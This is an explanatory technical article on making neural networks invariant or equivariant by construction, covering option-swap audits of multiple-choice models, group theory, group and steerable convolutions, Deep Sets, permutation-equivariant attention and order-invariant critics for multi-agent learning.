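# Neural networks that are invariant by construction: equivariant architectures, group averaging and canonicalization

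## What does it mean to build invariance into a network?

A neural network is invariant to a change in its input if the change doesn't affect its output. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. For example, training a network on quiz questions with shuffled options usually makes it less sensitive to their order, but the order may still affect its output on some questions. Invariance by construction means designing the network's computation so that a given change in the input never affects the output, whatever weights the network learns.

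There are three main ways to build invariance into a network. A designer can restrict each layer so that it respects the symmetry (equivariant layers), run an ordinary model on every transformed copy of the input and combine the results (group averaging), or put every input into a standard form before passing it to the model (canonicalization). Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, already use a version of the first method. They apply the same weights at every position, so shifting the image shifts the computed features with it.

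### A failure that takes two runs to see

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, audited models that return probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Companies have begun to use these models for decisions such as scoring candidates and admitting new clients. One test item describes a neighborhood with a wealthy side and a poor side, and the model must say which residents take drugs. The text does not settle the question, so the correct option is "Can't answer". Laya, a small open model, put probability 0.83 on option A, which read "poor people". When the researchers swapped the first two options, so that A read "rich people", Laya still put 0.84 on A.

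Across the benchmark's eleven categories, the swap changed Laya's choice in 22% to 33% of items, and the least stable model in the audit changed its choice in 72.6% of items in its worst category. Rerunning the audit with the items reshuffled changed only about 0.5% of decisions, so random variation between runs cannot explain the flips. Von, a model of about the same size that starts from the same pretrained encoder as Laya, has an attention mechanism that treats the options symmetrically, and it changed its choice in 0.0% of items in every category. The two models come from different developers and differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled comparison, but a rate of exactly zero in every category is what one would expect if the design guarantees invariance.

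Such a failure is easy to miss when a model is tested on only one version of an input. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example with Phi-3-mini, a small language model. The question asks what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical, in that order. The model answers A, which is correct. When the researchers rotate the options, it still answers A in all three trials and is wrong each time.

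A requirement of this kind is a relational property, meaning that it constrains a model's outputs for two or more related inputs taken together. Computer scientists also call it a hyperproperty, a term that *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced for computer systems in general. A trace is the record of one execution of a system. The rule "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a trace property, since one bad trace is enough to show that a system breaks it. Noninterference, a confidentiality policy, requires that the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. It is not a trace property, because whether a trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, where each set of traces represents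 a system that the policy allows.

For neural networks, Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, write the general form as follows:

for all x₁, …, x_k: Q(x₁, …, x_k) ⇒ R(f(x₁), …, f(x_k)).

Q is the relation among the inputs, and R is the relation that must then hold among the outputs. For the option swap, k is 2, Q holds when x₂ is x₁ with two options exchanged, and R holds when both outputs select the same option text. Showing a violation requires a pair of inputs that satisfies Q but whose outputs fail R. A single run cannot show a violation, because some invariant function, such as a constant function, would return the same output on that input.

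Invariance is the special case of a relational property in which the outputs must be equal and the relation between the inputs comes from a group. Other relational properties can allow the outputs to differ. Monotonicity, for example, requires only that the output never fall when certain inputs rise.

### The group that swaps two inputs

A group is a set of transformations that contains the identity (the transformation that changes nothing), the composition of any two members, and the inverse of each member (the transformation that undoes it). The smallest group that contains more than the identity has two members, the identity e and a swap s. Swapping twice restores the original, so s·s = e and s is its own inverse.

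A group action is a rule that specifies what each group element does to each input, consistently with composition. On pairs of numbers, the obvious rule is e(a,b) = (a,b) and s(a,b) = (b,a). Consistency means that applying s twice to a pair must give the same result as applying s·s once, and it does. The same group can also act on text, as in *Equi-Tuning* (Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2022), where s exchanges the words "Jump" and "Run".

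The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that the group can reach from it. The orbit of (3,1) contains (3,1) and (1,3). The orbit of (2,2) contains only (2,2), since swapping two equal numbers does nothing. The stabilizer of an input is the set of group elements that leave it unchanged, so (3,1) has the stabilizer {e} and (2,2) has the stabilizer {e, s}. Geometrically, s reflects the plane across the diagonal line a = b. The orbit of a point off the diagonal contains that point and its mirror image, while the orbit of a point on the diagonal contains only that point.

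*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) gives the two basic definitions. A function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every group element g, so it gives the same output on every member of an orbit. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), so applying g to the input applies g to the output. Invariance is the case of equivariance in which the group leaves every output unchanged.

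The sum a + b is invariant under swapping a and b. The function h(a,b) = (2a + b, a + 2b) is equivariant, because swapping its inputs swaps its outputs. For example, h(3,1) = (7,5) and h(1,3) = (5,7).

When two options trade places, the text of the chosen option should be invariant, and the letter in front of it should be equivariant, changing from A to B as the text moves. Laya's mistake was that the letter was invariant instead.

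### Checking a finished network, or designing one that cannot fail

One way to guarantee that a network has a property is to train it as usual and then prove that it does. The standard method treats two copies of the network, each with its own input, as one larger network. A solver then searches a bounded region for two related inputs whose outputs violate the property. If an exhaustive search finds none, the property holds throughout the region.

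Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, did this for fairness, among other properties. They asked whether changing a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity, while the other features vary only within a tolerance, could change a classification the network makes with high confidence. Without the confidence condition, no useful classifier could meet the requirement, because there are always near-identical inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Their networks had up to 50 neurons. On a dataset about the risk of reoffending, the solver found a counterexample for ethnicity within 26 seconds at confidence thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99, and proved the property at 0.999 in 171 minutes. The method approximates softmax, the function that turns a network's final scores into probabilities, and the error grows with the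 number of classes, so it handles only networks with two to five outputs.

Leaving the ethnicity column out of the input guarantees that the network is invariant to a change in ethnicity alone. This holds for every weight setting and takes no solver time. It does not cover the small changes in other features that the property of Athavale and colleagues also allows, and other columns can still act as proxies for ethnicity.

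Verifiers have improved since. SABRE, introduced by Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), tracks the difference between each neuron in one copy and the same neuron in the other. When its bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases where a difference is positive or negative. The team tested it on 817 problems, using networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons and time budgets of 7 minutes to 2 hours. Each problem was to determine whether two nearby inputs could produce outputs further apart than some limit. RaVeN, an earlier verifier, solved 115 problems and SABRE solved another 204, leaving 498 open. For the networks that classify digits and photographs, the region of inputs was only a small box around one image. Laya has 421 million parameters, and although parameters and neurons are different units, it is clearly much larger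 than these networks.

Verification has the advantage that it works on networks that are already trained and on properties that don't come from a group. A failed proof also often yields a concrete counterexample. However, a certificate covers only one set of weights and one region of inputs, so retraining the network requires a new certificate.

Francobaldi and colleagues take a middle course. They surround a network with simple upper and lower bounding functions and keep adjusting the weights until a solver, working only on the bounding functions, finds no more counterexamples. If the procedure succeeds, the guarantee covers the whole input domain, but it applies only to the final weights.

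To build invariance into a network, one proves before training that every function the architecture can express is invariant. The proof then holds for all weights and all inputs. This approach can also be combined with certifying a trained network, since a certificate for one ordering of the inputs extends to every ordering if the network is order-invariant.

### Three routes on one small function

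Suppose the output of the network f(a,b) = 2a + b should stay the same when its inputs are swapped. It generally changes, because the two weights differ. The table gives the values of f and of three versions modified to be invariant, on (3,1), the swapped input (1,3), and (2,2).

| Version | Formula | (3,1) | (1,3) | (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain function | 2a + b | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Tied weights | a + b | 4 | 4 | 4 |
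| Averaging over the swap | half of (2a + b) + (2b + a) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sorting, smallest first | 2·min(a,b) + max(a,b) | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Tying the weights is the simplest case of an equivariant layer. A general linear function w₁a + w₂b is invariant under the swap if w₁a + w₂b = w₁b + w₂a for every a and b. This rearranges to (w₁ − w₂)(a − b) = 0, so the two weights must be equal. The designer therefore gives the network one weight w and the formula w(a + b), and training can set w to any value. The table uses w = 1, but the outputs for (a, b) and (b, a) would also be equal at w = −40. The network can no longer represent 2a + b, or any other function that depends on the order of the inputs.

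Averaging keeps the original function f unchanged and evaluates it twice, once on each member of the orbit. For the input (3,1), the outputs are 7 and 5, and their mean is 6. The input (1,3) produces the same two outputs in the other order, so the mean is the same. This holds whatever f computes, so the method works with a large pretrained model as well as with a toy, but it requires one run of f per group element.

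Sorting turns both (3,1) and (1,3) into (1,3) before f is applied, so both inputs give f(1,3) = 5. The two outputs would again be equal for any f. Sorting smallest first is an arbitrary choice, but sorting largest first would only change the shared output to 7 and keep the invariance.

In the last column, tied weights and averaging give (2,2) the same output as (3,1), because both outputs here depend only on the sum of the two inputs. Sorting gives the two pairs different outputs. This does not mean averaging is weaker in general, because f is linear here, and averaging a linear function over the swap always gives a multiple of a + b. If f were a² + b, the average would be 7 on (3,1) and 6 on (2,2).

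### What the guarantee leaves out

All three repaired functions are exactly invariant, but on (3,1) they return 4, 6 and 5, and at most one of these can be correct for a given task. Invariance requires only that a function return the same output on inputs related by the group, so it doesn't guarantee that the output is correct. For example, the function that returns 0 on every input is invariant under every group.

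In practice, a model can behave almost like a constant function. In the audit by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, the commercial model Jev was nearly as stable as Von, and swapping the options changed at most 2.1% of its choices in any category. But on items whose text leaves the question open, Jev correctly abstained 99.5% of the time, which left almost no choices for the swap to change. A model that abstained on every item, including those whose text settles the question, would have a flip rate of zero and be useless.

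A network can also be built with the wrong symmetry. Another part of the same audit asked the models whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second. Swapping the sentences should turn a yes into a no, so the correct behaviour is equivariant. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose language model, answered yes on essentially every pair. It gave the stereotypical sentence a probability of 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. A network built to be invariant to this swap would have the same defect by construction, because it would have to give the same answer for both orders, and whenever one sentence is more stereotypical, that answer is wrong for one of them.

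## How do equivariant layers guarantee a symmetry?

Tying two weights was enough to make one linear function invariant to a swap. A deep network has many layers with nonlinear functions between them, so checking the whole network at once is impractical. Equivariance lets the designer check one layer at a time.

Suppose f₁ and f₂ are equivariant layers and g is any group element. Then

f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g f₁(x)) = g f₂(f₁(x)).

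The left equality holds because f₁ is equivariant, and the right one because f₂ is. The two layers together are therefore equivariant and, by the same argument, so is a stack F of any depth. If the network ends with an invariant function p, then p(F(gx)) = p(g F(x)) = p(F(x)), so x and gx get the same output. The proof depends only on the form of each layer, so the symmetry holds for any values of the weights, including throughout training.

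For example, swapping the inputs of the earlier function h(a,b) = (2a + b, a + 2b) swaps its outputs, so taking the larger output as a last step makes the result invariant. Kondor and Trivedi (2018) point out in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks* that adding one layer of this kind makes any equivariant network invariant. In practice, this layer often computes an average or a histogram of the last activations.

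The argument requires the group to act on the output of every layer, not only on the input. The action can differ from layer to layer, but the action on one layer's output must be the same as on the next layer's input.

### Which weight matrices commute with a shift?

An unrestricted linear layer with three inputs and three outputs has a 3 × 3 weight matrix W with nine free weights. Suppose we want the layer to be equivariant to the group of cyclic shifts. The shift P turns (x₁, x₂, x₃) into (x₃, x₁, x₂), and equivariance requires W(Px) = P(Wx) for every x. W must therefore commute with P, which we can also write as PWP⁻¹ = W.

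Multiplying by P on the left moves every row of W down by one place, and multiplying by P⁻¹ on the right moves every column one place to the right, with wrap-around at the edges. So W must stay the same when every entry moves one step diagonally. This makes the three entries on each wrapped diagonal equal, and the layer has three free weights a, b and c:

y₁ = a·x₁ + b·x₃ + c·x₂
y₂ = a·x₂ + b·x₁ + c·x₃
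y₃ = a·x₃ + b·x₂ + c·x₁

The matrix with rows (a, c, b), (b, a, c) and (c, b, a) is circulant. Each output is a weighted sum of the input at its own position and the inputs before and after it, with the same three weights at every position. This is a convolution with a three-weight filter that slides around a circle.

With a = 2, b = 1 and c = −1, the input (1, 5, 2) gives (−1, 9, 8). The shifted input (2, 1, 5) gives (8, −1, 9), which is the first output shifted by one place. If we change only the top-left weight from 2 to 3, the outputs become (0, 9, 8) and (10, −1, 9), which are not shifts of each other.

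The example has only one equation to solve because a matrix that commutes with P also commutes with P². In general, a layer's weight matrix W must satisfy ρ₂(g)W = Wρ₁(g) for every g in the group, where the representations ρ₁ and ρ₂ assign to g the matrices by which it acts on the layer's input and output. Finzi, Welling and Wilson (2021), in *A Practical Method for Constructing Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons for Arbitrary Matrix Groups*, prove that this constraint only has to be imposed on a set of generators, which are elements from which all the others can be built. The group of Rubik's cube moves has about 4 × 10¹⁹ elements, but 6 generators are enough. A continuous group also needs one equation for each of its dimensions.

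Since the equations are linear in W, a standard matrix decomposition finds every solution. One can then train ordinary weights and project them onto the solutions. In the example above, projection replaces the three entries on each diagonal with their mean. The decomposition is too slow once W has more than about 5,000 entries, so Finzi and colleagues also give an iterative method for larger layers. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) builds on their work in studying feedforward networks for cyclic groups.

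Shift equivariance reduces the number of weights in a dense layer on a 28 × 28 image from 784² = 614,656 to 784. Using a 3 × 3 filter, which has only nine weights, is a separate decision based on the idea that nearby pixels matter most.

Tying too many weights can also give a layer symmetries that the data lack. If b = c in the example, the layer commutes with all six reorderings of the three inputs, not just the three shifts. This is appropriate for a set (the subject of the next section) but not for a sequence. Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Poczos (2017), in *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing*, give weight-sharing schemes for any discrete group action and, under some conditions, guarantee that the layer remains sensitive to other transformations.

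### Group convolution for quarter turns

An ordinary convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, show that convolving a rotated image with a filter gives the same result as convolving the original image with the filter turned back by the same angle, and then rotating the output. So a single filter responds differently after the rotation. But if the layer contains copies of the filter at all four 90° rotations, the response that came from one copy before the image was rotated comes from another copy afterward.

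This is the lifting layer, the first layer of their network. It learns one filter, makes copies turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and convolves the image with each, which gives four output maps. Here is a version small enough to check by hand, with a 2 × 2 image and a filter of the same size, so that there is only one position. The image has 5 and 1 in its top row and 2 and 0 in its bottom row. The filter subtracts the top-right pixel from the top-left one. Turning the filter clockwise in quarter turns gives the responses

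5 − 1 = 4, 1 − 0 = 1, 0 − 2 = −2, 2 − 5 = −3.

If we turn the image clockwise by 90 degrees, its rows become (2, 5) and (0, 1), and the responses are (−3, 4, 1, −2), the same four numbers shifted by one place. On a larger image, each of the four maps also rotates.

The later layers, called group layers, receive four maps for each feature, so their filters have four planes. Turning such a filter by 90 degrees means rotating each plane and moving it to the next place in the cycle of four. Like the lifting layer, a group layer learns one filter and applies all four turned versions. In the 2 × 2 example there is nothing to rotate inside a plane, so the group layer is a 4 × 4 circulant matrix with four free weights. With 3 × 3 filters, a group layer with one input feature and one output feature has 36 weights, while an ordinary layer between the same four input maps and four output maps would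 have 144.

In formulas, let f(h) be the value of a feature at the group element h, which here stands for a position together with an orientation. The group layer with filter ψ computes

(f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ_h f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h).

Transforming the input by u replaces f(h) by f(u⁻¹h). Substituting uh for h in the sum restores f(h) and turns the second factor into ψ(g⁻¹uh) = ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h). The new output at g is therefore the old output at u⁻¹g, which is the old output transformed by u.

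The last step pools over the group by taking the largest of the four orientation values at each position, which gives one map that rotates with the image. In the 2 × 2 example, the largest value is 4 before and after the turn. For classification, the network also pools over positions, which makes the output invariant. For segmentation (labeling every pixel), it should keep the positions, since the labels have to rotate with the image. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) uses a final pooling layer over orientations for both kinds of task.

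Pooling over orientations after every layer would be simpler, but it loses information. If a feature records an eye without its orientation, later layers can't detect whether the eye and the mouth are turned the same way. Cohen and Welling tested this on 62,000 randomly rotated handwritten digits, keeping the number of parameters roughly equal. An ordinary seven-layer network had a test error of 5.03%, compared with 3.21% for the version that pooled over rotations after every layer and 2.28% for the version that pooled only at the end. A later section discusses whether such gains hold up for larger models and more data.

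The extra computation comes from the larger number of feature maps, because rotating the filters takes almost no time. The guarantee also requires the four maps of a feature to share one bias. If a pooling step keeps only every second pixel, the network remains equivariant only to shifts by an even number of pixels.

### Are there equivariant linear layers that are not convolutions?

Under fairly general conditions there are none. Kondor and Trivedi proved that a feed-forward network is equivariant to a compact group if and only if the linear map in every layer is a generalized convolution,

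(f ∗ k)(u) = Σ_v f(uv⁻¹) k(v),

or a version of it adapted to the layer's index set. For shifts, uv⁻¹ is just u − v, and the formula becomes the familiar one. Compact groups include all finite groups and the rotations. The shifts of the infinite plane are not compact, but Kondor and Trivedi note that their analysis extends to them with small modifications.

The theorem also assumes that each layer is a linear map followed by a pointwise nonlinearity, and that the group can move any neuron position in a layer to any other. Shifts can move any pixel to any other, but swapping "he" and "she" in a vocabulary never turns "he" into "table", so that swap does not meet the second condition. The constraint on W still applies there and one can solve it, but the theorem does not describe the solutions. The theorem does not cover attention either, because attention isn't a fixed linear map.

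The earlier composition argument proves one direction. *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (Cohen, Geiger and Weiler, 2018) gives a short derivation of the other. A general linear map has a weight κ(g, g′) for every pair of output position g and input position g′. Equivariance requires κ(ug, ug′) = κ(g, g′) for every u, so the weight depends only on g⁻¹g′, the input position relative to the output position. This is the diagonal rule from the 3 × 3 example.

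Their derivation starts from an integral over input positions. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) shows that this form is not fully general on continuous domains, because an equivariant linear map can also have a singular part. For example, the identity map copies the value at a single point, which no ordinary integral can do. This difference disappears on a finite grid of pixels.

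### Continuous rotations and steerable features

There are infinitely many rotation angles, so a layer cannot keep a separate map for each. Steerable networks instead keep a short vector at each position, together with a rule for how the vector changes when the image rotates. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, compare a gray-scale image with a field of arrows, such as the directions of motion in a video. Rotating the image moves each gray value without changing it, while rotating the field moves each arrow and also turns it. The rule is a representation ρ, which the designer chooses for each intermediate layer, much like the number of channels.

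The filter k now assigns a matrix to each offset x, and it must satisfy

k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g)⁻¹.

This constraint is also linear, so one can solve it once and let training adjust only the coefficients of the solutions. A rotation changes the angle of an offset but not its length, so the constraint restricts how the filter varies with angle but not with distance. For example, suppose the input is gray-scale and the output should be an arrow. The filter with components R(r)·cos φ and R(r)·sin φ, where r is the distance, φ the angle and R any function, meets the constraint because increasing φ by θ rotates the pair by θ. Turning the output arrow does not change its length, so the length can serve as an invariant feature at the end.

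A feature of frequency n is a pair of numbers that turns by nθ when the image turns by θ. Weiler and Cesa use the fact that every representation of a compact group splits into basic blocks of this sort, called irreducible representations, so they only need to solve the constraint for each pair of blocks. A few frequencies can then describe a smooth function of the angle at every angle, just as a few Fourier coefficients can describe a smooth wave. The algebra is exact for every angle, but a square pixel grid maps onto itself only under quarter turns. The section on what remains to be verified discusses the resulting aliasing errors.

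### Why an ordinary activation function can break the symmetry

A pointwise nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each number separately. If the group only moves numbers around, applying ReLU before or after the move gives the same result. For example, the shifted outputs (−1, 9, 8) and (8, −1, 9) become (0, 9, 8) and (8, 0, 9), which are still shifts of each other. This is why Cohen and Welling could use ReLU without breaking equivariance.

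An arrow is different, because rotating it mixes its two components. Rotating (1, 0) by a half turn gives (−1, 0), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Applying ReLU first leaves (1, 0) unchanged, and the half turn then gives (−1, 0). With tanh, the two orders agree for a half turn because tanh is odd, meaning that tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), but they disagree for a 45-degree rotation. Rotating (1, 0) first and then applying tanh gives about (0.61, 0.61), and the other order gives about (0.54, 0.54).

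*A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (Pacini, Dong and colleagues, 2024) identifies every combination that works. The table lists the main cases but omits two families in which the group rescales features by powers of a fixed number.

| What the group does to the features | Continuous pointwise functions that preserve equivariance |
|---|---|
| Permutes them | All, including ReLU and tanh |
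| Permutes them and flips some signs | Odd functions, such as tanh |
| Permutes them and multiplies them by positive factors | Functions linear on each side of zero, such as ReLU |
| Rotates them by arbitrary angles | Only multiplication by a constant |

The last row implies that a network exactly equivariant to all rotations can have only invariant features if it uses pointwise nonlinearities. Such a network can classify a shape, but it can't do tasks like segmentation, where the output must rotate with the input. Finite groups that act by permuting features avoid this problem, and *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* (2025) restricts its analysis to this setting.

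For continuous rotations, designers use other nonlinearities. A norm nonlinearity changes the length of a feature vector and keeps its direction. A gated nonlinearity multiplies the vector by a number computed from a separate invariant feature. Both are exactly equivariant, but Finzi and colleagues proved that gates with equivariant linear layers cannot approximate every equivariant function. Such a network cannot combine two vectors, for example in a dot product, so Finzi and colleagues add a layer that multiplies features together.

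A Fourier-based nonlinearity computes the feature's values at several sample angles, applies an ordinary function to each, and transforms the result back. According to *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024), Weiler and Cesa found that this generally performs better than norm nonlinearities. However, the equivariance is not always exact. In *Nonlinearities in Steerable SO(2)-Equivariant CNNs*, Franzen and Wand (2021) give an algorithm that is exactly equivariant for polynomials and approximately equivariant, with adjustable accuracy, for other functions. A polynomial produces only finitely many new frequencies, so enough samples capture all of them. ReLU produces infinitely many, so sampling does not guarantee exact equivariance.

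### What the designer has to decide before training

The method for building equivariant networks has changed little. *Piecewise Linear Equivariant Maps for Compact Groups* (2026) describes it as choosing a representation for each layer and alternating equivariant affine maps (linear maps plus a bias) with equivariant nonlinear maps, whose form depends strongly on the representations. Much recent work applies this method to transformers.

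In *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, Ông and Bökman (2026) make the core components of an image transformer equivariant to any finite group of rotations and reflections, using hexagonal patches for sixfold symmetry. They prove that, with a single attention head, their layer can express every equivariant attention map that ordinary attention can, so in that case the restriction removes only maps that break the symmetry. They report better accuracy at equal parameter counts but call the results preliminary.

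*Platonic Transformers* (2025) changes less of the architecture. It computes attention relative to a set of reference frames taken from the symmetries of a Platonic solid, such as a cube. It has the same computation graph as a standard transformer and uses the same amount of compute, but it is only approximately equivariant to the full group of rotations, reflections and shifts.

All of these designs require choosing the group before training, and too large a group can remove distinctions the task needs. A digit classifier that is invariant to half turns, for example, must give a 6 and an upside-down 6 the same label, even though an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. Weiler and Cesa make the choice less rigid by using smaller groups in deeper layers. Edges in a photograph occur at every angle while whole scenes are usually upright, so the early layers can respect all rotations and the later ones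 fewer. Later layers can't restore a symmetry that an earlier layer has dropped, because the composition argument covers only the transformations that every layer respects.

The designer must also know how the group acts on the features of every layer. For pixels or coordinates, this follows from geometry. For text, swapping two words has a clear effect on the input tokens, but the designer must define its effect on the hidden features. The section on word swaps describes how researchers have done this for recurrent networks.

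The biggest practical obstacle is applying these constraints to existing models. The weights of a trained language model generally satisfy none of them. Projecting each weight matrix onto the equivariant solutions, as in the 3 × 3 example, would change every layer, and the resulting network might no longer be able to do its task. In most cases the designer has to train the equivariant network from scratch.

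## How can a network ignore the order of set elements or of agents?

The circulant layer for three inputs respects three of their six orderings. A set has no order, so a network that processes sets should respect all six, or all n! for n elements. Researchers have found simple layers that do this, and others have applied them to teams of agents.

### Summing over the elements

The order of the terms does not affect a sum. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, build a whole network on this fact. It applies the same function φ to every element, adds the results, and passes the sum to a second function ρ:

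f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) ), summing over all x in X.

Both φ and ρ can be ordinary neural networks, and f is invariant whatever their weights.

Zaheer and colleagues also proved that, conversely, every invariant function has this form if the elements come from a countable collection, such as the words of a vocabulary. Suppose the possible elements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and φ maps element number c to 4⁻ᶜ. The set of elements 1 and 3 then has the sum 1/4 + 1/64, which is 0.101 in base 4, so the digits show exactly which elements are present. Different sets therefore have different sums, and ρ can assign any output to each set.

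Sets of real numbers need a different φ. For the set {1, 5, 2} and φ(x) = (x, x², x³), the three sums are 8, 30 and 134. These sums determine the coefficients of the polynomial t³ − 8t² + 17t − 10, whose roots are 1, 2 and 5. They therefore determine the set, so ρ can return any function of it, such as its largest element.

### How many numbers must the sum contain?

Suppose we drop the cubes and use φ(x) = (x, x²). The set {1, 5, 2} now gives the sums 8 and 30. But the set {4, 2 + √3, 2 − √3}, roughly {4, 3.73, 0.27}, gives the same sums, and its largest element is 4 instead of 5. Since ρ receives the same two numbers for both sets, the network must get the maximum wrong for at least one of them.

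Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* that, for sets of up to M real numbers, a sum with M dimensions is enough to represent every continuous invariant function. With fewer dimensions, some of these functions, including the maximum, cannot be represented exactly by any continuous φ and ρ.

The proof starts by assuming that ρ(Σφ(x)) equals the maximum. If two sets of the same size have equal sums of φ, they must then have the same largest element. Removing that element from both leaves smaller sets whose sums are still equal, so their largest elements also agree. Repeating this shows that the two sets are identical. The sum is therefore a continuous one-to-one map from lists of M increasing numbers into a space with fewer than M dimensions, which a standard result in topology rules out.

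The 4⁻ᶜ construction needs only one dimension because it doesn't require φ to be continuous. Wagstaff and colleagues show that for sets of rational numbers, some functions can be written with a one-dimensional sum only if φ is discontinuous at every point, and no neural network can represent such a φ. Zaheer and colleagues had conjectured that the sum form extends to sets of real numbers of any size, and this result refutes the conjecture for continuous functions. According to *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021), the limit on dimension also holds when the network only has to approximate the function.

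All of this concerns the worst case. Summing the elements takes only one dimension, however large the set is. Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to sum at most 10 digits and tested them on as many as 100. Deep Sets generalized to the longer lists much better than two kinds of recurrent network, which read the digits in order. With images of handwritten digits, Deep Sets gave the wrong total for about 40% of sets of 50. Misreading 1% of single digits would produce roughly that error rate, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.39.

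### An equivariant layer with two weights

Some tasks need one output per element, for example a score for how unusual each member of a set is. These outputs should be reordered along with the inputs. As with the shifts, the weight matrix W must satisfy PWP⁻¹ = W, but now for every permutation matrix P. Multiplying by P and P⁻¹ applies the same reordering to the rows and the columns. Some reordering moves any diagonal entry to any other diagonal position, so the diagonal entries must all be equal. Likewise, some reordering moves any off-diagonal entry to any other off-diagonal position, so those must be equal too. No reordering moves an entry from the diagonal to a place off it. This leaves two free weights, λ and γ, and the layer computes

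yᵢ = λxᵢ + γ(x₁ + … + xₙ).

With λ = 2 and γ = 1, the input (1, 5, 2) has the sum 8 and gives (10, 18, 12). The reordered input (2, 1, 5) gives (12, 10, 18), so the output is reordered in the same way. The same two weights also work for a set of four: the input (1, 5, 2, 4) has the sum 12 and gives (14, 22, 16, 20). An unrestricted layer would need 9 weights for three elements and 16 new ones for four.

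When each element is a vector, λ and γ become matrices. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) writes the layer as L₁(xᵢ) + L₂(Σ xⱼ), with the sum taken over the other elements, and notes that networks built from such layers are universal in both the invariant and equivariant cases. Reordering the set only permutes the features, so any pointwise activation function preserves the symmetry.

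### Self-attention without positions

In the two-weight layer, every element receives the same sum. Self-attention, the main operation in transformers, lets each element weight the others differently. The layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from each element, using the same three matrices for all of them. The output for element i is a weighted average of all the values vⱼ, with weights given by the softmax of the products qᵢ·kⱼ over j.

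The theorem of Kondor and Trivedi doesn't cover attention, but its permutation equivariance can be checked directly. Let Q, K and V be the matrices whose rows are the queries, keys and values. Reordering the elements by a permutation matrix P turns them into PQ, PK and PV. The matrix of products QKᵀ becomes PQKᵀPᵀ, and softmax acts on each row separately, so the weight matrix A becomes PAPᵀ. Because PᵀP is the identity, the output AV becomes PAPᵀPV = PAV, which is the old output in the new order.

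The other parts of a transformer block process each element separately with shared weights, so they are equivariant too. Language transformers deliberately add position information, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differ only in order. The section on options and documents explains how to limit this information to the places where order matters.

*Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) leaves out the positions and replaces the sum at the end with attention. Its pooling step uses one or more learned seed vectors as queries and the set elements as keys and values. Each seed produces one output vector, a weighted average over the set. Reordering the set does not change these averages, and the outputs come in the order of the seeds. A seed of zeros weights every element equally, so ordinary averaging is a special case.

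Attention between all pairs of n elements takes time proportional to n². Lee and colleagues reduce this to nm by letting the elements exchange information through m learned vectors. This layer is also equivariant.

The Set Transformer paper compared its network with networks that process each element alone and then pool. On predicting the largest number in a set, the mean error was 2.13 with average pooling, 1.90 with sum pooling, 0.21 with the Set Transformer and 0.14 with max pooling, which suits this task perfectly. On counting the different characters among 6 to 10 handwritten images, where the network has to compare images with each other, accuracy rose from 44% with separate processing and pooling to 60% with the Set Transformer. Learned pooling did not always help. In classifying shapes from 5,000 points, a version with attention layers reached 90.4% accuracy with simple pooling and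 87.8% with learned pooling. All of these networks are exactly invariant, so the differences come from what each one can learn.

### A critic for up to 200 agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by acting in a shared environment and receiving rewards. Many methods train them with a centralized critic, a network that estimates future reward from all the agents' observations and actions. A standard critic receives these as one list, in an order the designer picks arbitrarily. Ten interchangeable agents have 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, and the critic has to learn that they all have the same value.

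The reduction is smaller when agents can be in the same state, because many orderings then produce the same list. If each of ten agents is in one of five states, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 ordered lists, but only 1,001 possible combinations of how many agents are in each state. The reduction is therefore about 9,800-fold, although ten agents have 3,628,800 orderings. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the search space for an invariant critic grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

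In *PIC*, Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2019) built a critic that ignores the order of the agents. Each layer multiplies an agent's features by one matrix, multiplies the sum of the other agents' features by another, and adds the results. Apart from a scaling factor, this is the two-weight layer for vectors. Max pooling over the agents then makes the output invariant. For 100 agents, this critic has 46,000 parameters, compared with 413,000 for the ordinary one.

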